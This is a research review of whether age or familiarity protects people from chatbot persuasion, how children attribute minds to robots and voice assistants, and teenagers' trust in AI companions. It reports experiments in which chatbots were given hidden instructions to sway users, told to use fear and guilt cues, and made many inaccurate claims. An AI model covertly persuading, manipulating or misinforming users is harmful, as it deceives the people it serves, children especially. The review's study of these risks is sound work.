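Much larger experiments might seem able to settle the question, but comparing two age groups takes far more people than measuring an average effect. Suppose researchers split a sample into a younger half and an older half. The estimate for each half is less precise than the estimate for everyone, and subtracting one from the other combines their errors. If SE is the standard error of the overall effect (roughly, how much the estimate would vary by chance), then

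SE of the age difference = √(2·SE² + 2·SE²) = 2·SE

An age difference half the size of the overall effect is also measured half as precisely, so detecting it as reliably as the overall effect takes four times the precision. Because precision grows only with the square root of the sample size, that requires 16 times as many people.

The largest of these studies, *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), reports three experiments in which 42,357 British adults took part a total of 76,977 times. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, discussed it with one of 19 language models instructed to change their mind, and rated it again. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average and, across all the versions tested, moved opinions by about 9 points compared with a control group. A month after the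 first experiment, between 36% and 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained.

The contents list of the study's supplement shows no analysis of the persuasive effect by age. It does show an indirect check, in which the team reweighted participants to match the British census on age, sex and education. The results barely changed. They would probably have changed more if chatbots were far more persuasive with one age group and the sample included few people of that age.

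The reweighting check would miss a moderate difference between age groups, though. Suppose people over 55 make up 40% of adults but only 20% of participants, and a chatbot moves them 5 points further than everyone else. Weighting them by their share of adults would raise the average effect by only one point. As in the headline experiments, older people who join online studies may also be unusual for their age, and reweighting can't correct for that.

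The researchers also tried tailoring the arguments to each person. In the first experiment they gave the model the participant's initial opinion and reasons, and in later ones they added details such as age, gender, education and politics. Tailoring added only 0.43 points to an effect of 8.5. If a 25-year-old and a 70-year-old needed very different arguments, we would expect tailoring by a model that knew their ages to add more than that. But this comparison doesn't test whether the same argument would persuade one of them more than the other.

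Older research on how people persuade one another gives a better reason to expect a small age difference. Hackenburg and colleagues cite experiments in which new information shifted political opinions in the same direction, largely regardless of people's demographics or starting beliefs. If chatbots persuade in much the same way, age may not matter much for political arguments. It could still matter when an argument is long and complicated, or when older people know more about the subject.

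### Voters and chatbots

In *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) tested whether chatbots could change opinions that are supposed to be hard to move. Before the 2024 US presidential election, 2,306 Americans talked to a chatbot that argued for either Donald Trump or Kamala Harris. The conversation moved their preference between the candidates by about 3 points on a 100-point scale, and roughly a third of that shift remained after 41 days. On a less familiar subject, a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalize psychedelic drugs, the shift was 10 to 23 points, depending on the group. Chatbots also moved opinions in experiments in Canada and Poland.

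One of the journal's referees asked for breakdowns by characteristics such as age, education and race. The team added a causal forest, a machine-learning method for finding which kinds of people respond most to a treatment. The referee then objected that the paper should label this analysis as exploratory. A search through many characteristics usually turns up some that seem to matter, so a new experiment would have to confirm any pattern by age.

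The most realistic of the large experiments had a different problem, a tiny main effect. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) gave 3,160 registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota a chatbot to use as an everyday assistant. After four weeks, one group's chatbot received hidden instructions to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. The other participants kept an ordinary chatbot, and at the end of the experiment some of them had a single conversation about basic income with a chatbot that argued openly against their view.

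Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinions on basic income by 0.034 standard deviations, while one openly persuasive conversation moved them by 0.36. In a vote on paying everyone $1,500 a month, these effects would shift an estimated 1% and 21% of votes, respectively. The hidden campaign had few chances to work because the chatbot brought up basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and four in ten people in that group never encountered the subject.

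The standard error of the hidden effect was 0.018. If the campaign had worked only on the older half of participants, the two halves would have differed by about 0.07, with a standard error of 0.036, which just misses statistical significance. The open conversation is a better test for an age difference, but a difference of less than about 0.15, or two fifths of the whole effect, would still often go undetected.

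### Do experience and trust protect people?

Researchers can test two of the reasons for thinking digital natives resist persuasion, even without comparing ages directly. One is that people who know chatbots well have learned their weaknesses, and the other is that people who distrust chatbots are on their guard.

Neither experience nor trust predicted who reversed their judgment in the trolley experiment. The result for experience is weak evidence, because the intervals for the switch dilemma are consistent with experienced users having anywhere from 0.4 to 4 times the odds of reversing that inexperienced users had. To measure experience, the researchers asked only whether participants had ever used a language model, so someone who had tried one once counted the same as a daily user.

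The result for trust is easier to believe, because trust had almost no estimated effect in either dilemma and varied within both age groups. But the trust questions were about AI in general, such as whether it usually produces correct results. Someone who doubts that may still find a chatbot's argument about a trolley convincing, because they can follow the reasoning without trusting the chatbot.

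Velez and colleagues preregistered comparisons between different kinds of users. The hidden campaign moved people who trusted the platform by 0.060 standard deviations and those who did not by 0.021, but a gap that size could easily be chance (p = 0.38). The campaign also had a larger effect on people who had used the platform most in the first four weeks and on those who had reported moderate use of AI before the study, though most of the differences between groups could also be chance. If using chatbots taught people to resist them, the heaviest users should have moved least. These results don't support that idea, but they are too imprecise to rule it out.

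A younger person who talks to chatbots more often than an older person could change their views more over a year, even if each conversation had less effect on them.

In the eight-week experiment, researchers used participants' earlier conversations to predict how often basic income could come up. The third of participants with the most predicted openings had an average of 1.87 persuasive conversations, compared with 0.78 for the third with the fewest, but they were no more persuaded. This is somewhat reassuring, although participants had little exposure to the persuasive material. The sentences that mentioned basic income came to about 54 words in a typical hidden conversation, compared with 212 in the open one. The finding may not apply to someone who discusses their problems with a chatbot for an hour every evening.

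### Knowing that it is a machine

In most of these experiments, participants knew they were dealing with an AI system. Lin and colleagues told them so, and the Kobe researchers showed the ChatGPT screen partly to make it obvious. Participants' opinions still shifted, as they did in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's policy conversations.

Salvi, Horta Ribeiro, Gallotti and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, had participants debate online against either another person or GPT-4, without telling them which. Most of those who faced GPT-4 realized that it was an AI. Yet participants agreed more with their opponent when they thought it was an AI than when they thought it was human.

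People might plausibly give in more readily to machines than to other people. Losing an argument to a program may be less embarrassing than losing to a stranger. One referee for the election experiments also suggested that people may see an AI system as more objective than a person when it talks about policy.

But the experimenters randomly assigned who would face GPT-4, not what participants would believe about their opponent, so the link may run the other way. Someone who finds an opponent's case unusually convincing may then decide that no ordinary person could have written it. The style of the replies could also explain both the persuasion and the belief, because fluent, well-organized paragraphs full of facts are persuasive and are also a sign that a chatbot wrote them.

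Researchers have to vary whether people believe they are talking to a human or a machine, while keeping the chatbot the same, to separate these explanations. Velez and colleagues cite an experiment by Boissin and colleagues (2025) in which conversations with a language model reduced belief in conspiracy theories even when people perceived the model as human. This makes it less likely that deference to machines explains the chatbot's success, though believing it is a machine could still have a smaller effect in either direction.

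Whichever explanation is right, recognizing the chatbot did not stop people from agreeing with it. If the first explanation is correct, people who quickly spot a chatbot might even be slightly easier for it to persuade.

Noticing the attempt to persuade is a more promising defense, and some warnings about a chatbot's aims do reduce its effect. But the eight-week experiment shows that noticing is not enough by itself. People who had the open conversation about basic income were far more likely to say that the chatbot was trying to persuade them than people who chatted about an unrelated, apolitical subject, by 1.55 standard deviations. Their opinions also moved the most. A long, forceful argument is both easier to notice and more convincing than a passing remark, so noticing probably didn't make people more persuadable, but it didn't protect them enough to outweigh the strength of the argument.

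The hidden campaign, by contrast, made people only slightly more likely (by 0.13 standard deviations) to think the chatbot was trying to persuade them. People exposed to it used the chatbot as much as other participants did and trusted it about equally, but were less inclined to recommend it or keep using it after the study.

### Manipulative cues and ordinary facts

The evidence suggests that chatbots often persuade people without using pressure or guilt trips. A digital native who has seen thousands of pushy advertisements may be quick to recognize those tactics, but that would probably be a limited defense against a chatbot.

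Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested manipulation more directly than the other teams. They ran nine experiments with 10,101 people in the United States, the United Kingdom and India, using Google's Gemini 3 Pro. Participants considered a public policy, divided an imaginary sum between a safe and a risky investment fund, or chose between two invented food supplements. Some then talked to a chatbot with a hidden goal, such as promoting the risky fund. Others talked to a chatbot that also had explicit instructions to use manipulative cues, such as appeals to fear or guilt. A third group only read cards that favored one side.

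The chatbot was most effective on investments. Among people who at first preferred the other fund, 35% switched after reading the cards, 62% after talking to a chatbot given only a goal, and 65% after talking to one told to manipulate them. Talking to a chatbot also made people more likely to risk real money. When participants could keep a small bonus or stake some of it on their chosen strategy, 52% of card readers staked some, compared with 60% and 62% of those who had talked to the two chatbots.

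Explicitly telling the chatbot to manipulate people usually made it little more persuasive. In the policy experiments, these instructions raised the share of its messages that contained a manipulative cue from 8.8% to 30.3%, but didn't clearly increase its persuasiveness. The main exception was health, where 55% of people switched supplements after talking to the chatbot with instructions to manipulate, compared with 41% for the chatbot with only a goal and 46% for the cards.

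In the policy conversations, participants were less likely to move toward the chatbot's side when it appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to when it disparaged other groups or cast doubt on the participants' surroundings. These are only correlations, and the chatbot may have used fear and guilt when it was already failing to persuade. Still, they give no reason to think that someone who can spot a guilt trip is protected from the main source of the chatbot's influence.

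The DeepMind team compared results between experimental conditions and countries, but not between age groups. Of 24 comparisons between Indian participants and British or American ones, 22 showed statistically significant differences. So a chatbot's effect seems to depend on the user's characteristics, and age may be one of them.

In the policy experiments, the researchers also stopped participants from leaving the browser window so that they couldn't look up the campaign groups, which were invented. A skilled internet user who routinely checks claims in another tab might do better in real life than in these experiments, whatever their age.

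Fact-checking matters because chatbots seem to persuade largely by supplying facts, or what look like facts. Hackenburg and colleagues compared eight ways of instructing their models. Telling the model to concentrate on facts and evidence worked best, making it 27% more persuasive than simply telling it to be as persuasive as possible. Techniques from psychology, such as appealing to the listener's moral values, did worse than that simple instruction. Across the instructions, each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more change in opinion.

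Many of these claims were wrong. When the researchers told a March 2025 version of GPT-4o to concentrate on information, it made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, and 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. To spot the false ones, a person would have to know the subject or look the claims up, and nine minutes is too short to look up 25. Resisting this kind of persuasion takes the skill that headline tests measure, and young adults are no better at it than older adults and probably somewhat worse.

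The false claims don't seem to have been what made the models persuasive. In one comparison, the researchers told a model to make up information. The accuracy of its claims fell by only 2.5 percentage points, and it was no more persuasive. That drop is too small to show whether people would notice a chatbot that lied constantly.

### Harder to persuade or better at judging?

Even if studies clearly showed that young adults change their minds less, that would not mean they are better at recognizing manipulation, because they might also ignore good arguments. The counterarguments in the trolley experiment contained no emotional pressure, and neither dilemma has an agreed right answer, so an older person who reversed their judgment may have thought it over and learned something. Tamura and colleagues warn against treating these changes of mind as mistakes.

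To find out who judges better, researchers could have a chatbot make a sound case to half of the participants and a misleading case to the other half. The results might look like this (the numbers are invented):

| Average change of opinion, in points | Sound case | Misleading case | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Younger adults | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| Older adults | 12 | 8 | 4 |

The younger adults in this example are harder to persuade but no better at telling a sound argument from a misleading one. None of the large experiments reports such a comparison between age groups, and most measure persuasion in general rather than manipulation.

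These studies also leave out the youngest digital natives. Hackenburg and colleagues recruited only adults, Velez and colleagues recruited only registered voters, and the youngest participant in the trolley experiment was 19. Researchers have good ethical reasons to hesitate before instructing a chatbot to manipulate a 13-year-old, and debriefing a child afterwards may not undo the effect as well as it would for an adult. But results from university students can't show how a chatbot influences a child who isn't sure whether the chatbot has feelings.

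## Do children think voice assistants and chatbots have minds?

Suppose a talking toy tells a six-year-old that it will be lonely if she switches it off. If she believes it, she has a good reason to keep playing. She is also less likely to ask who made the toy say this, because she thinks it is asking for company on its own, as a friend would.

Children's beliefs about machines affect whether they notice attempts to influence them. "Having a mind" covers several beliefs, and children hold some more readily than others. Few school-age children say that a robot or an AI system is alive, but many think that it is smart or can think for itself. The share who think it has feelings ranges from about a fifth to well over half, depending on the machine. These beliefs generally weaken with age, but many teenagers still hold them.

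### Why people see minds in machines

The best-known explanation of anthropomorphism comes from the psychologist Nicholas Epley and colleagues, who proposed three causes in 2007. People know more about human minds, especially their own, than about most other things, so they use that knowledge to interpret unfamiliar things (elicited agent knowledge). They also want to understand and predict what goes on around them, and even a thought like "the printer hates me" feels better than having no explanation (effectance motivation). Finally, they want company, so lonely people are more likely to find a companion in an object (sociality motivation).

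All three plausibly apply to children. A five-year-old knows a lot about people but nothing about language models, is still learning how most things work, and needs an adult's help to visit a friend.

*Anthropomorphism in Children's Interactions with LLM Chatbots* (Jayathilake and Ma, 2026) uses Epley's theory to organize 35 studies of children and chatbots. Many of the chatbots had features that fit one or more of his causes of anthropomorphism. In 19 studies, they had human-like personas, such as Noel, a 12-year-old with low vision. In 16, they acted as supportive companions, and in 14, they adjusted their help to the child, which made them easier to deal with.

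In ten studies, children talked to chatbot characters that didn't look human, such as a tree, an emu and a lagoon, and still treated them as social partners. Jayathilake and Ma conclude that conversation alone may be enough, in which case giving a chatbot a robot's face would not stop children from seeing a mind in it. But some of these characters also had voices, cartoon faces or moving bodies, so the studies don't isolate the effect of conversation.

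### A robot in a closet

Before chatbots became common, much of the evidence came from studies of robots. In *Robovie, You’ll Have to Go into the Closet Now* (2012), Kahn, Kanda and colleagues had 90 American children spend 15 minutes with Robovie, a humanoid robot on wheels. It greeted each child by name, showed them an aquarium, played a guessing game and asked for a hug, which 94% of the children gave. An experimenter then interrupted the game and put the robot in a closet, while it said that this was unfair, that its feelings were hurt and that it was scared of being alone in the dark. The researchers then interviewed each child for about 50 minutes.

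| Share of children who said that | Age 9 | Age 12 | Age 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robovie is intelligent | 93% | 73% | 70% |
| Robovie has feelings | 67% | 70% | 43% |
| Robovie can be their friend | 83% | 87% | 60% |
| They could trust Robovie with a secret | 60% | 60% | 50% |
| It was not all right to put Robovie in the closet | 57% | 70% | 37% |

Far fewer children (14%) called Robovie a living being. Another 48% said it wasn't one, and the rest put it somewhere in between or said neither answer fitted. One child described it as "half living, half not". So most children who thought the robot had feelings did not think it was alive, a combination they would rarely have met in anything else.

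The 15-year-olds attributed less of a mind to Robovie than the younger children did, but 60% of them still thought it could be their friend. Each age group had only 30 children, so small differences in the table mean little. Kahn and colleagues didn't test adults, and they point out that teenagers may be the most skeptical age group.

The figures for feelings may be high because Robovie had just told the children that it had feelings. The researchers wrote those lines, so the interviews partly measure how readily children believe what a machine says about itself. They don't reliably show what children would have thought unprompted, but they are useful for predicting how children might respond to a chatbot designed to appeal to their sympathy. In the interviews, 88% of the children agreed with Robovie's complaint that stopping the game was unfair.

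The researchers had controlled Robovie over a wireless network the whole time. Near the end of the interview, they told each child that another child thought a person at a nearby computer was controlling the robot, and asked whether the other child was right. 81% rejected this correct explanation, and the older children did no better than the younger ones.

The children had just spent a quarter of an hour with a robot whose every line came from someone else, and most did not accept this even when an adult suggested it. Still, it was reasonable to guess that the robot worked by itself, and many adults might have done the same. The children also had no particular reason to expect a trick.

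### Smart, alive or able to feel

Children seem to use different evidence for intelligence and for feelings. In *Hey Google is it OK if I eat you?* (Druga, Breazeal and colleagues, 2017), 26 children aged 3 to 10 played with two voice assistants (Amazon's Alexa and Google Home), a toy robot (Cozmo) and a chatbot (Julie). All the 6- to 10-year-olds who rated Alexa said it was smarter than they were, compared with 43% for Google Home and 20% for Cozmo. Among the 3- and 4-year-olds, 20% said this of Alexa. These percentages are very rough because only about five children rated each device in most groups, so 20% may be a single child.

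The older children often tied a device's intelligence to how much information it had. Two of them who thought Cozmo had feelings pointed to its moving parts and its "confused eyes, angry eyes, happy eyes", and dismissed the other devices as flat cylinders. A child can therefore think a smart speaker is very intelligent but has no feelings.

Children under about six are less sure whether robots are alive or have minds. In *Preschoolers’ anthropomorphizing of robots*, 93% of 5-year-olds correctly said that animals are alive and 84% that ordinary objects are not, but their answers about two robots were no better than guesses. They mostly denied that Dash, a simple toy robot, could think, feel or talk, and were evenly split about Nao, a humanoid one. The 3-year-olds' answers to these questions were close to chance even for animals, so their answers about robots may depend more on how well they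 understood the questions than on what they believe about robots.

From then on, children become less likely to see minds in machines. *The minds of machines* (2023) asked 127 children aged 4 to 11 about Alexa, the Roomba robot vacuum cleaner and a humanoid robot. The children attributed some mental abilities to all three, but older children attributed fewer.

Children's ideas about what a voice assistant knows also become more sensible with age. In *Is the Device Always Right?*, Girouard (2021) compared 4- and 5-year-olds with 7- and 8-year-olds, using a voice assistant unfamiliar to all of them. The younger children attributed more human-like traits to it and trusted it to provide personal information about the researcher, which it had no obvious way of knowing. The older children trusted it about science and culture, where a voice assistant is more likely to be right.

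In Langer and colleagues' experiment, 37 children aged 6 to 10 tried to tell a "SmartBot's" work from a teacher's and also answered questions about the SmartBot itself. Of these children, 95% said it was not alive and only 22% said it had feelings, but 49% said it could think for itself. The share who thought it always gave correct information was also 22%. Older children were no less likely to see human qualities in it, though a study this small could have missed a modest decline with age.

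Far fewer children thought the SmartBot had feelings than thought Robovie did. The samples were small and the questions differed, but the machines also behaved differently. The SmartBot only produced text and pictures, whereas Robovie hugged children and pleaded with them. If this difference explains the gap, a company can do a lot to make children believe its product has feelings.

Adults can also think of voice assistants as having minds. *Children and adults produce distinct technology- and human-directed speech* found no reliable difference between adults' and children's answers when they were asked whether Alexa seemed like a real person. The estimate was imprecise, so there could be a real difference in either direction.

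### Friend and machine at once

Chatbots built on large language models hold much better conversations than the Alexa of 2017, which often failed to understand children's questions. Jayathilake and Ma reviewed 35 studies and found that children formed some kind of social relationship with the chatbot in 20 of them. Some children saw it as a close friend or a parental figure, and others saw it as a teacher or a teammate in a game. Romantic relationships appeared only among teenagers.

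Children also explain a chatbot's failures in human terms. When it went silent, some said it was hungry, tired, scared or dead. When it gave a poor answer, some said it was stupid or hadn't been listening. This fits Epley's second cause, the wish to understand, since none of these children could have diagnosed a software fault. A failure that might remind an adult that they are using a program can give a child another reason to think the chatbot is alive.

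In eight of the studies, some children knew that the chatbot was a machine but still treated it as a friend. A child might say that people had programmed it, then ask it what its favorite color was or whether it was happy. Jayathilake and Ma call this "dual consciousness" and regard it as the most protective of the patterns they found, because these children remember that the chatbot is a machine.

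Knowing that a chatbot is programmed may protect children less than one would expect. The child who asks about favorite colors already knows this, and it doesn't seem to change how they talk to the chatbot. Adults in the persuasion experiments also knew they were talking to an AI system and still changed their opinions. A parent who explains that "it's only a computer" may be telling the child something they already know. Explaining that a company decides what the computer says might be more useful, since a child needs to know this to recognize an attempt to influence them.

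Chatbots sometimes remind users that they are AI, with disclaimers such as "As an AI language model...". Some older children recognized these disclaimers and could predict them. Jayathilake and Ma found no sign of this in the youngest group, children under about seven, and infer that they are not capable of this kind of understanding.

The evidence for that inference is thin. Only two studies reported that children recognized disclaimers, and few of the 35 studies included children under six, so perhaps nobody asked the youngest children about them. The review also counted a study of children aged 5 to 8 under both of the developmental stages that this range covers, so its comparisons between ages are less precise than they look. Still, the inference is probably right for the disclaimer quoted above, because a five-year-old who has never heard of a language model can't learn much from being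 told that she is talking to one.

Most of the studies also involved a single session or a few short ones, so they show how children respond to a new chatbot, which may be quite different from how they see one after a year of daily use. Jayathilake and Ma cite research in which more frequent users of text chatbots found them more human-like, while Druga and colleagues cite earlier work in which children with more experience of technology reasoned more carefully about what robots are.

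### A red panda called Fluffo

Kim, Chin and colleagues (2025), in *Young children's anthropomorphism of an AI chatbot*, studied an age group mostly missing from the review. They asked 23 children aged 5 and 6 to make up stories based on a drawing. Each child did this with a chatbot, with a parent, and with both together, for up to ten minutes each time. The chatbot ran on GPT-4 and appeared on screen as Fluffo, an animated red panda. A researcher checked every reply before the computer read it aloud. Only two children had ever used an AI chatbot, though 12 used a smart speaker every day.

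Afterwards the researchers asked the children yes-or-no questions about what Fluffo and their parent could do, with five questions on each kind of ability.

| Average number of "yes" answers out of 5 | Fluffo | Parent |
|---|---|---|
| Perceiving, such as seeing and hearing | 4.00 | 4.95 |
| Feeling, such as being happy or sad | 3.57 | 4.86 |
| Imagining, such as pretending and joking | 3.71 | 4.57 |
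| Knowing, such as understanding and learning | 4.44 | 4.85 |

Children put their parents ahead of Fluffo on every kind of ability, and the gap was widest for feelings. Even so, they attributed most of the listed feelings to Fluffo, an animated panda they had met that day. Similarly, *A Robot Is Not Worth Another* notes that children generally give robots human characteristics but still distinguish robots' abilities from people's.

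These scores are vulnerable to response bias, because a child who says "yes" to every question gets the highest possible score. The children gave Fluffo lower scores than they gave their parents, so not all of them were doing this. But the researchers didn't ask the same questions about a lamp or a stuffed animal, so we can't tell how differently the children saw Fluffo from ordinary objects. Some of the "yes" answers were also close to correct, because the system did take in what the children said, and most adults would loosely call that hearing.

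The children enjoyed spending time with Fluffo. Of the 19 who named a favorite session, eight chose the one with Fluffo alone, seven chose the one with both Fluffo and their parent, and four chose the one with only their parent. For a future session, half of the 20 who answered wanted both Fluffo and their parent.

During the stories, the children wore a cap that shines near-infrared light through the scalp and measures changes in blood oxygen, a sign of brain activity. The researchers had usable recordings from 18 of them. They focused on the dorsomedial prefrontal cortex, a region behind the forehead that helps people work out what others know or intend. Children who credited Fluffo with more ability to see and hear had more activity on the right side of this region than the others when they were alone with it (a correlation of 0.68), but less than the others when a parent joined in (−0.66).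 There was no link when the children were with only the parent.

Kim and colleagues suggest that a child who believes the chatbot perceives things tries harder to work out what it is thinking, and that a parent can take over part of this work by explaining odd replies. If so, that would be a good reason to sit with a young child who is using a chatbot. But the session with both partners always came last, when the children had already spent time with Fluffo and may have been used to it. The researchers also measured activity in each session against the average of all three, so a child who was above average in one session had to be below average in another, which could account for part of the reversal.

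Lower activity in the brain region also doesn't show that a parent's presence makes a child harder to influence, because Fluffo wasn't used to influence anyone. In an exploratory analysis, children with more activity in that region while alone with Fluffo also reported feeling more scared at the end of the visit, though hardly any were very scared. The average rating was 1.27 on a scale that started at 1, and the highest rating anyone gave was 4.

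Toys with a built-in chatbot talk like Fluffo and have a body like Cozmo's. If talking and moving each make children more likely to think a machine has feelings, these toys may have a stronger effect than a smart speaker or a character on a screen. A child can also take a toy to bed, with no parent there to explain what it says.

### Are children only pretending?

Children pretend a lot, so perhaps they talk about machines' feelings the way they talk about a doll's. The psychologist Herbert Clark argued in 2008 that people treat robots as characters. Someone can comfort a robot without believing it is sad, just as a theater audience can care about a king on stage without thinking the actor rules anything.

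Kahn and colleagues considered this objection and doubted that it explained their results. The children mostly stuck to their views through a long interview in which the researchers sometimes challenged them, and their behavior toward Robovie matched what they said. The most direct evidence comes from a doctoral dissertation by Rachel Severson, a member of the team. When children aged 7 and 10 said that an object had a mental or moral quality, she asked whether they had to pretend that it did. They said they had to pretend for a stuffed dog but not for a robot dinosaur.

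Severson's question is good because it lets children use a distinction they know well from their own games. But it doesn't settle the matter for chatbots, which nobody could ask about in 2010. Jayathilake and Ma think children who befriend a chatbot while knowing it is a machine are willingly suspending disbelief, which is closer to Clark's view. Children may also sometimes be experimenting when they seem to believe. A six-year-old girl in Druga and colleagues' workshop went from device to device asking whether it was OK if she ate them, presumably to see what would happen.

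Children's answers to questions like these are hard to interpret. For example, Langer and colleagues asked children whether the teacher, Ms. Shelby, was alive, had feelings, could feel offended and had friends. On average, children said "yes" to only 54% of these questions, although at least the first three are true of any real teacher. Perhaps they thought of Ms. Shelby as a character in a story, which she effectively was to them. Since they gave such answers about a human, their answers about a robot shouldn't be taken too literally either.

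Pretense may not protect children much. A girl who is only playing along when her toy says it is lonely may still play for another half hour, and the company that made the toy gains just as much as if she had believed it.

### Does seeing a mind lead to being influenced?

*The Minds That Matter* (Grigoreva Crean and Tasimi, 2025) is the closest test of this question. It reports three experiments with 287 American children aged 6 to 9, in which the researchers told children what robots could think or feel instead of asking what they believed. In the second experiment, 96 children saw pictures of four robots that differed only in color. The researchers said one could understand things, remember and make choices, another could feel emotions such as love and sadness, and a third could feel hunger, pain and tiredness. Each of these three had only the abilities described, and the fourth had none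 of them. Children rated the robots from 0 ("not at all") to 3 ("a lot").

| Average rating | No mind | Thinks | Has emotions | Has bodily feelings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Would like to be friends with it | 1.27 | 2.03 | 1.98 | 1.75 |
| Would like to learn from it | 0.99 | 2.02 | 1.62 | 1.51 |
| Is nice | 1.56 | 1.94 | 2.45 | 2.02 |
| Is smart | 0.79 | 2.28 | 1.51 | 1.34 |

Children were more willing to learn from the robots with emotions or hunger than from the robot with no mind, and even rated them as smarter. Feelings, unlike understanding, don't qualify a robot to teach, and the researchers had said explicitly that these robots could not understand anything. This is good evidence that believing a machine can feel makes children more open to learning from it.

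By about nine and a half, children no longer rated the robots with only emotions or bodily feelings as smarter than the mindless robot. Older children were also less keen to befriend robots in general or learn from them.

The third experiment tested whether children would believe a robot, not just want to learn from it. Two robots gave different names for an unfamiliar object, and children chose which name to accept. From about seven and a half, children accepted the thinking robot's answer over the emotional robot's more often than chance. Younger children showed no clear preference. When children chose which robot's generosity to copy, those of all ages were about equally likely to pick either, so having emotions gave a robot no special influence even over generosity.

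This last experiment didn't include the mindless robot, so it can't show whether a machine with feelings is more believable than one without. The robots were also only pictures, and none tried to mislead anyone. A child who has talked to a chatbot every evening for months might give its feelings more weight than a child who has only heard about a robot's feelings would give those.

Liking or respecting a machine can also discourage children from contradicting it. Robovie complimented every child on their orange shoes, although the shoes were not orange. All the children remembered this mistake in the interview, but 58% had not corrected it at the time. When the researchers asked these children why, 37% said they had wanted to be polite or that the situation was awkward. One child said they had just met the robot and didn't want to embarrass it.

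### Robots that give wrong answers

*Children conform, adults resist* (Vollmer, Read and colleagues, 2018) measured influence more directly, with a task that the psychologist Solomon Asch devised in the 1950s. Asch asked people which of three lines was as long as a fourth, after several actors posing as participants had all given the same wrong answer. The right answer was easy to see, but people went along with the group about a third of the time. Vollmer and colleagues replaced the actors with three small humanoid robots, which all gave the same wrong answer in 12 of the 18 rounds.

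Adults made more mistakes when they sat with human actors, as in Asch's experiments, but not when they sat with robots. Children aged 7 to 9 did worse with the robots than alone. This happened only in the rounds where the robots were wrong, so the robots weren't simply distracting them. When the children made a mistake in these rounds, they picked the same line as the robots 74% of the time, compared with about 50% if they had chosen at random between the two wrong lines.

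The evidence for a sharp difference between children and adults is weaker than the paper's title suggests. Only 20 adults and 22 children sat with the robots, in separate experiments, and the researchers didn't test whether the robots' effect was reliably larger for children. The children heard that they were taking an eye test, whereas the adults had read that the research was about how humans and robots see, which may have put them on their guard.

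The experiment also doesn't show that children conformed because they thought the robots had minds, since the researchers didn't ask how participants saw the robots. Children may give in more easily to any group. A comparison with human classmates would have shown whether robots have less influence than people, but the experiment didn't include one because it is hard to get several children to act convincingly. The children may also have been deferring to the adult who had introduced the robots and treated them as fellow participants. Vollmer and colleagues acknowledge this but reply that robots usually belong to someone, so they can pass on their owner's authority in real life too.

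That reply fits AI products well. A chatbot on a school tablet has the school's apparent approval, whatever the child thinks about its mind.

### Learning from a machine's mistakes

However, children don't believe everything a machine tells them. Psychologists use the term selective trust for choosing whom to believe based on what one knows about them, such as how often they have been right. Langer and colleagues cite an experiment in which preschoolers used a computer's past accuracy to decide whether to trust it. They also mention research in which 5- and 6-year-olds sometimes preferred to get facts from a person rather than the internet.

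This seems to conflict with Vollmer and colleagues' results. Their robots were wrong two thirds of the time about something the children could see for themselves, yet the children still went along with some of the answers. The most likely explanation is that the children did not always believe what they said. They had to answer aloud, right after the robots, and Asch found that people who wrote their answers down in private resisted the group more. An experimenter could check this by having half of the children answer privately.

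A child can go along with a chatbot without believing what it says. A false fact about history does harm mostly when the child believes it, but a seller whose chatbot urges the child to buy a game upgrade only needs the child to go along.

Selective trust also depends on noticing mistakes. In Druga and colleagues' workshop, a seven-year-old who knew a lot about sloths tested the voice assistants with questions about them. Alexa didn't answer and Google Home did, so she decided that Google was a little smarter. It was a clever test for 2017, but a device could pass just by answering. Chatbots in 2026 will answer almost any question about sloths, and she would be able to catch their errors only because she had already studied the subject.

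Keeping track of a machine's mistakes also doesn't help a child notice manipulation that relies on accurate facts. If a chatbot has been right about sloths, spelling and the planets, she has good reason to trust it, even if its maker then has it recommend one of the company's own games.

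## Do teenagers trust AI companions, and which teenagers trust them most?

Teenagers are less likely than younger children to think that machines have feelings, but they are more likely to discuss their own feelings with AI. According to Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026), 48% of Americans aged 16 and 17 who use AI have discussed their feelings or personal problems with it, compared with 29% of users aged 9 to 12.

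An AI companion is a chatbot designed or used as a friend, partner or confidant. Character.AI and Replika were designed for this, but ChatGPT also becomes a companion when someone tells it about a bad day at school. Companies that make money from subscriptions and advertising have a reason to keep such conversations going, so companions are a likely place for teenagers to encounter manipulation.

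Half of American teenagers say they trust what AI companions tell them little or not at all, while nearly a quarter trust it a lot. Younger teenagers are somewhat more trusting than older ones. Lonely teenagers turn to AI with personal problems more than others do, but it is less clear that they trust it more.

### How many teenagers use companions?

The answer ranges from one teenager in eight to nearly three in four, depending on the survey and the question. *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs* (Robb and Mann, 2025) gives the highest figure, from a survey for Common Sense Media. This nonprofit advises families about technology and recommends that nobody under 18 use companions. *How Teens Use and View AI* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) gives lower figures from a Pew survey. Common Sense Media also ran a broader census of children's AI use in March 2026. The results of all three surveys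 are weighted to match American children of the relevant ages.

| | Spring 2025 (Common Sense Media) | Fall 2025 (Pew) | March 2026 (census) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ages | 13–17 | 13–17 | 9–17 |
| Number surveyed | 1,060 | 1,458 | 1,204 |
| Subject of the survey | AI companions | Chatbots | AI of any kind |
| Have used it | 72% | 64% | 86% |
| Have used it for emotional support or to discuss feelings | 12% | 12% | about 32% |

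The 72% figure for companion use conflicts with the 64% figure for chatbot use, because anyone who uses a companion also uses a chatbot. The gap is wider than chance would normally produce.

The most likely explanation is the definition of a companion that teenagers read in the spring survey. It covered ChatGPT and Claude as well as Character.AI, and its examples included chatting about "your day, interests, or anything on your mind". A 15-year-old who had once talked to ChatGPT about a favorite band could truthfully say yes. Robb and Mann acknowledge that some teenagers may also have counted homework help, which the definition excluded. About a third of their sample came from an online panel that people choose to join. Those people may use more technology than other teenagers, and the weighting may not fully correct for this.

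In both surveys, 12% of teenagers reported using AI for emotional support. Only slightly more of Pew's teenagers (16%) had used a chatbot for casual conversation. So the surveys differ mostly in how they define a companion.

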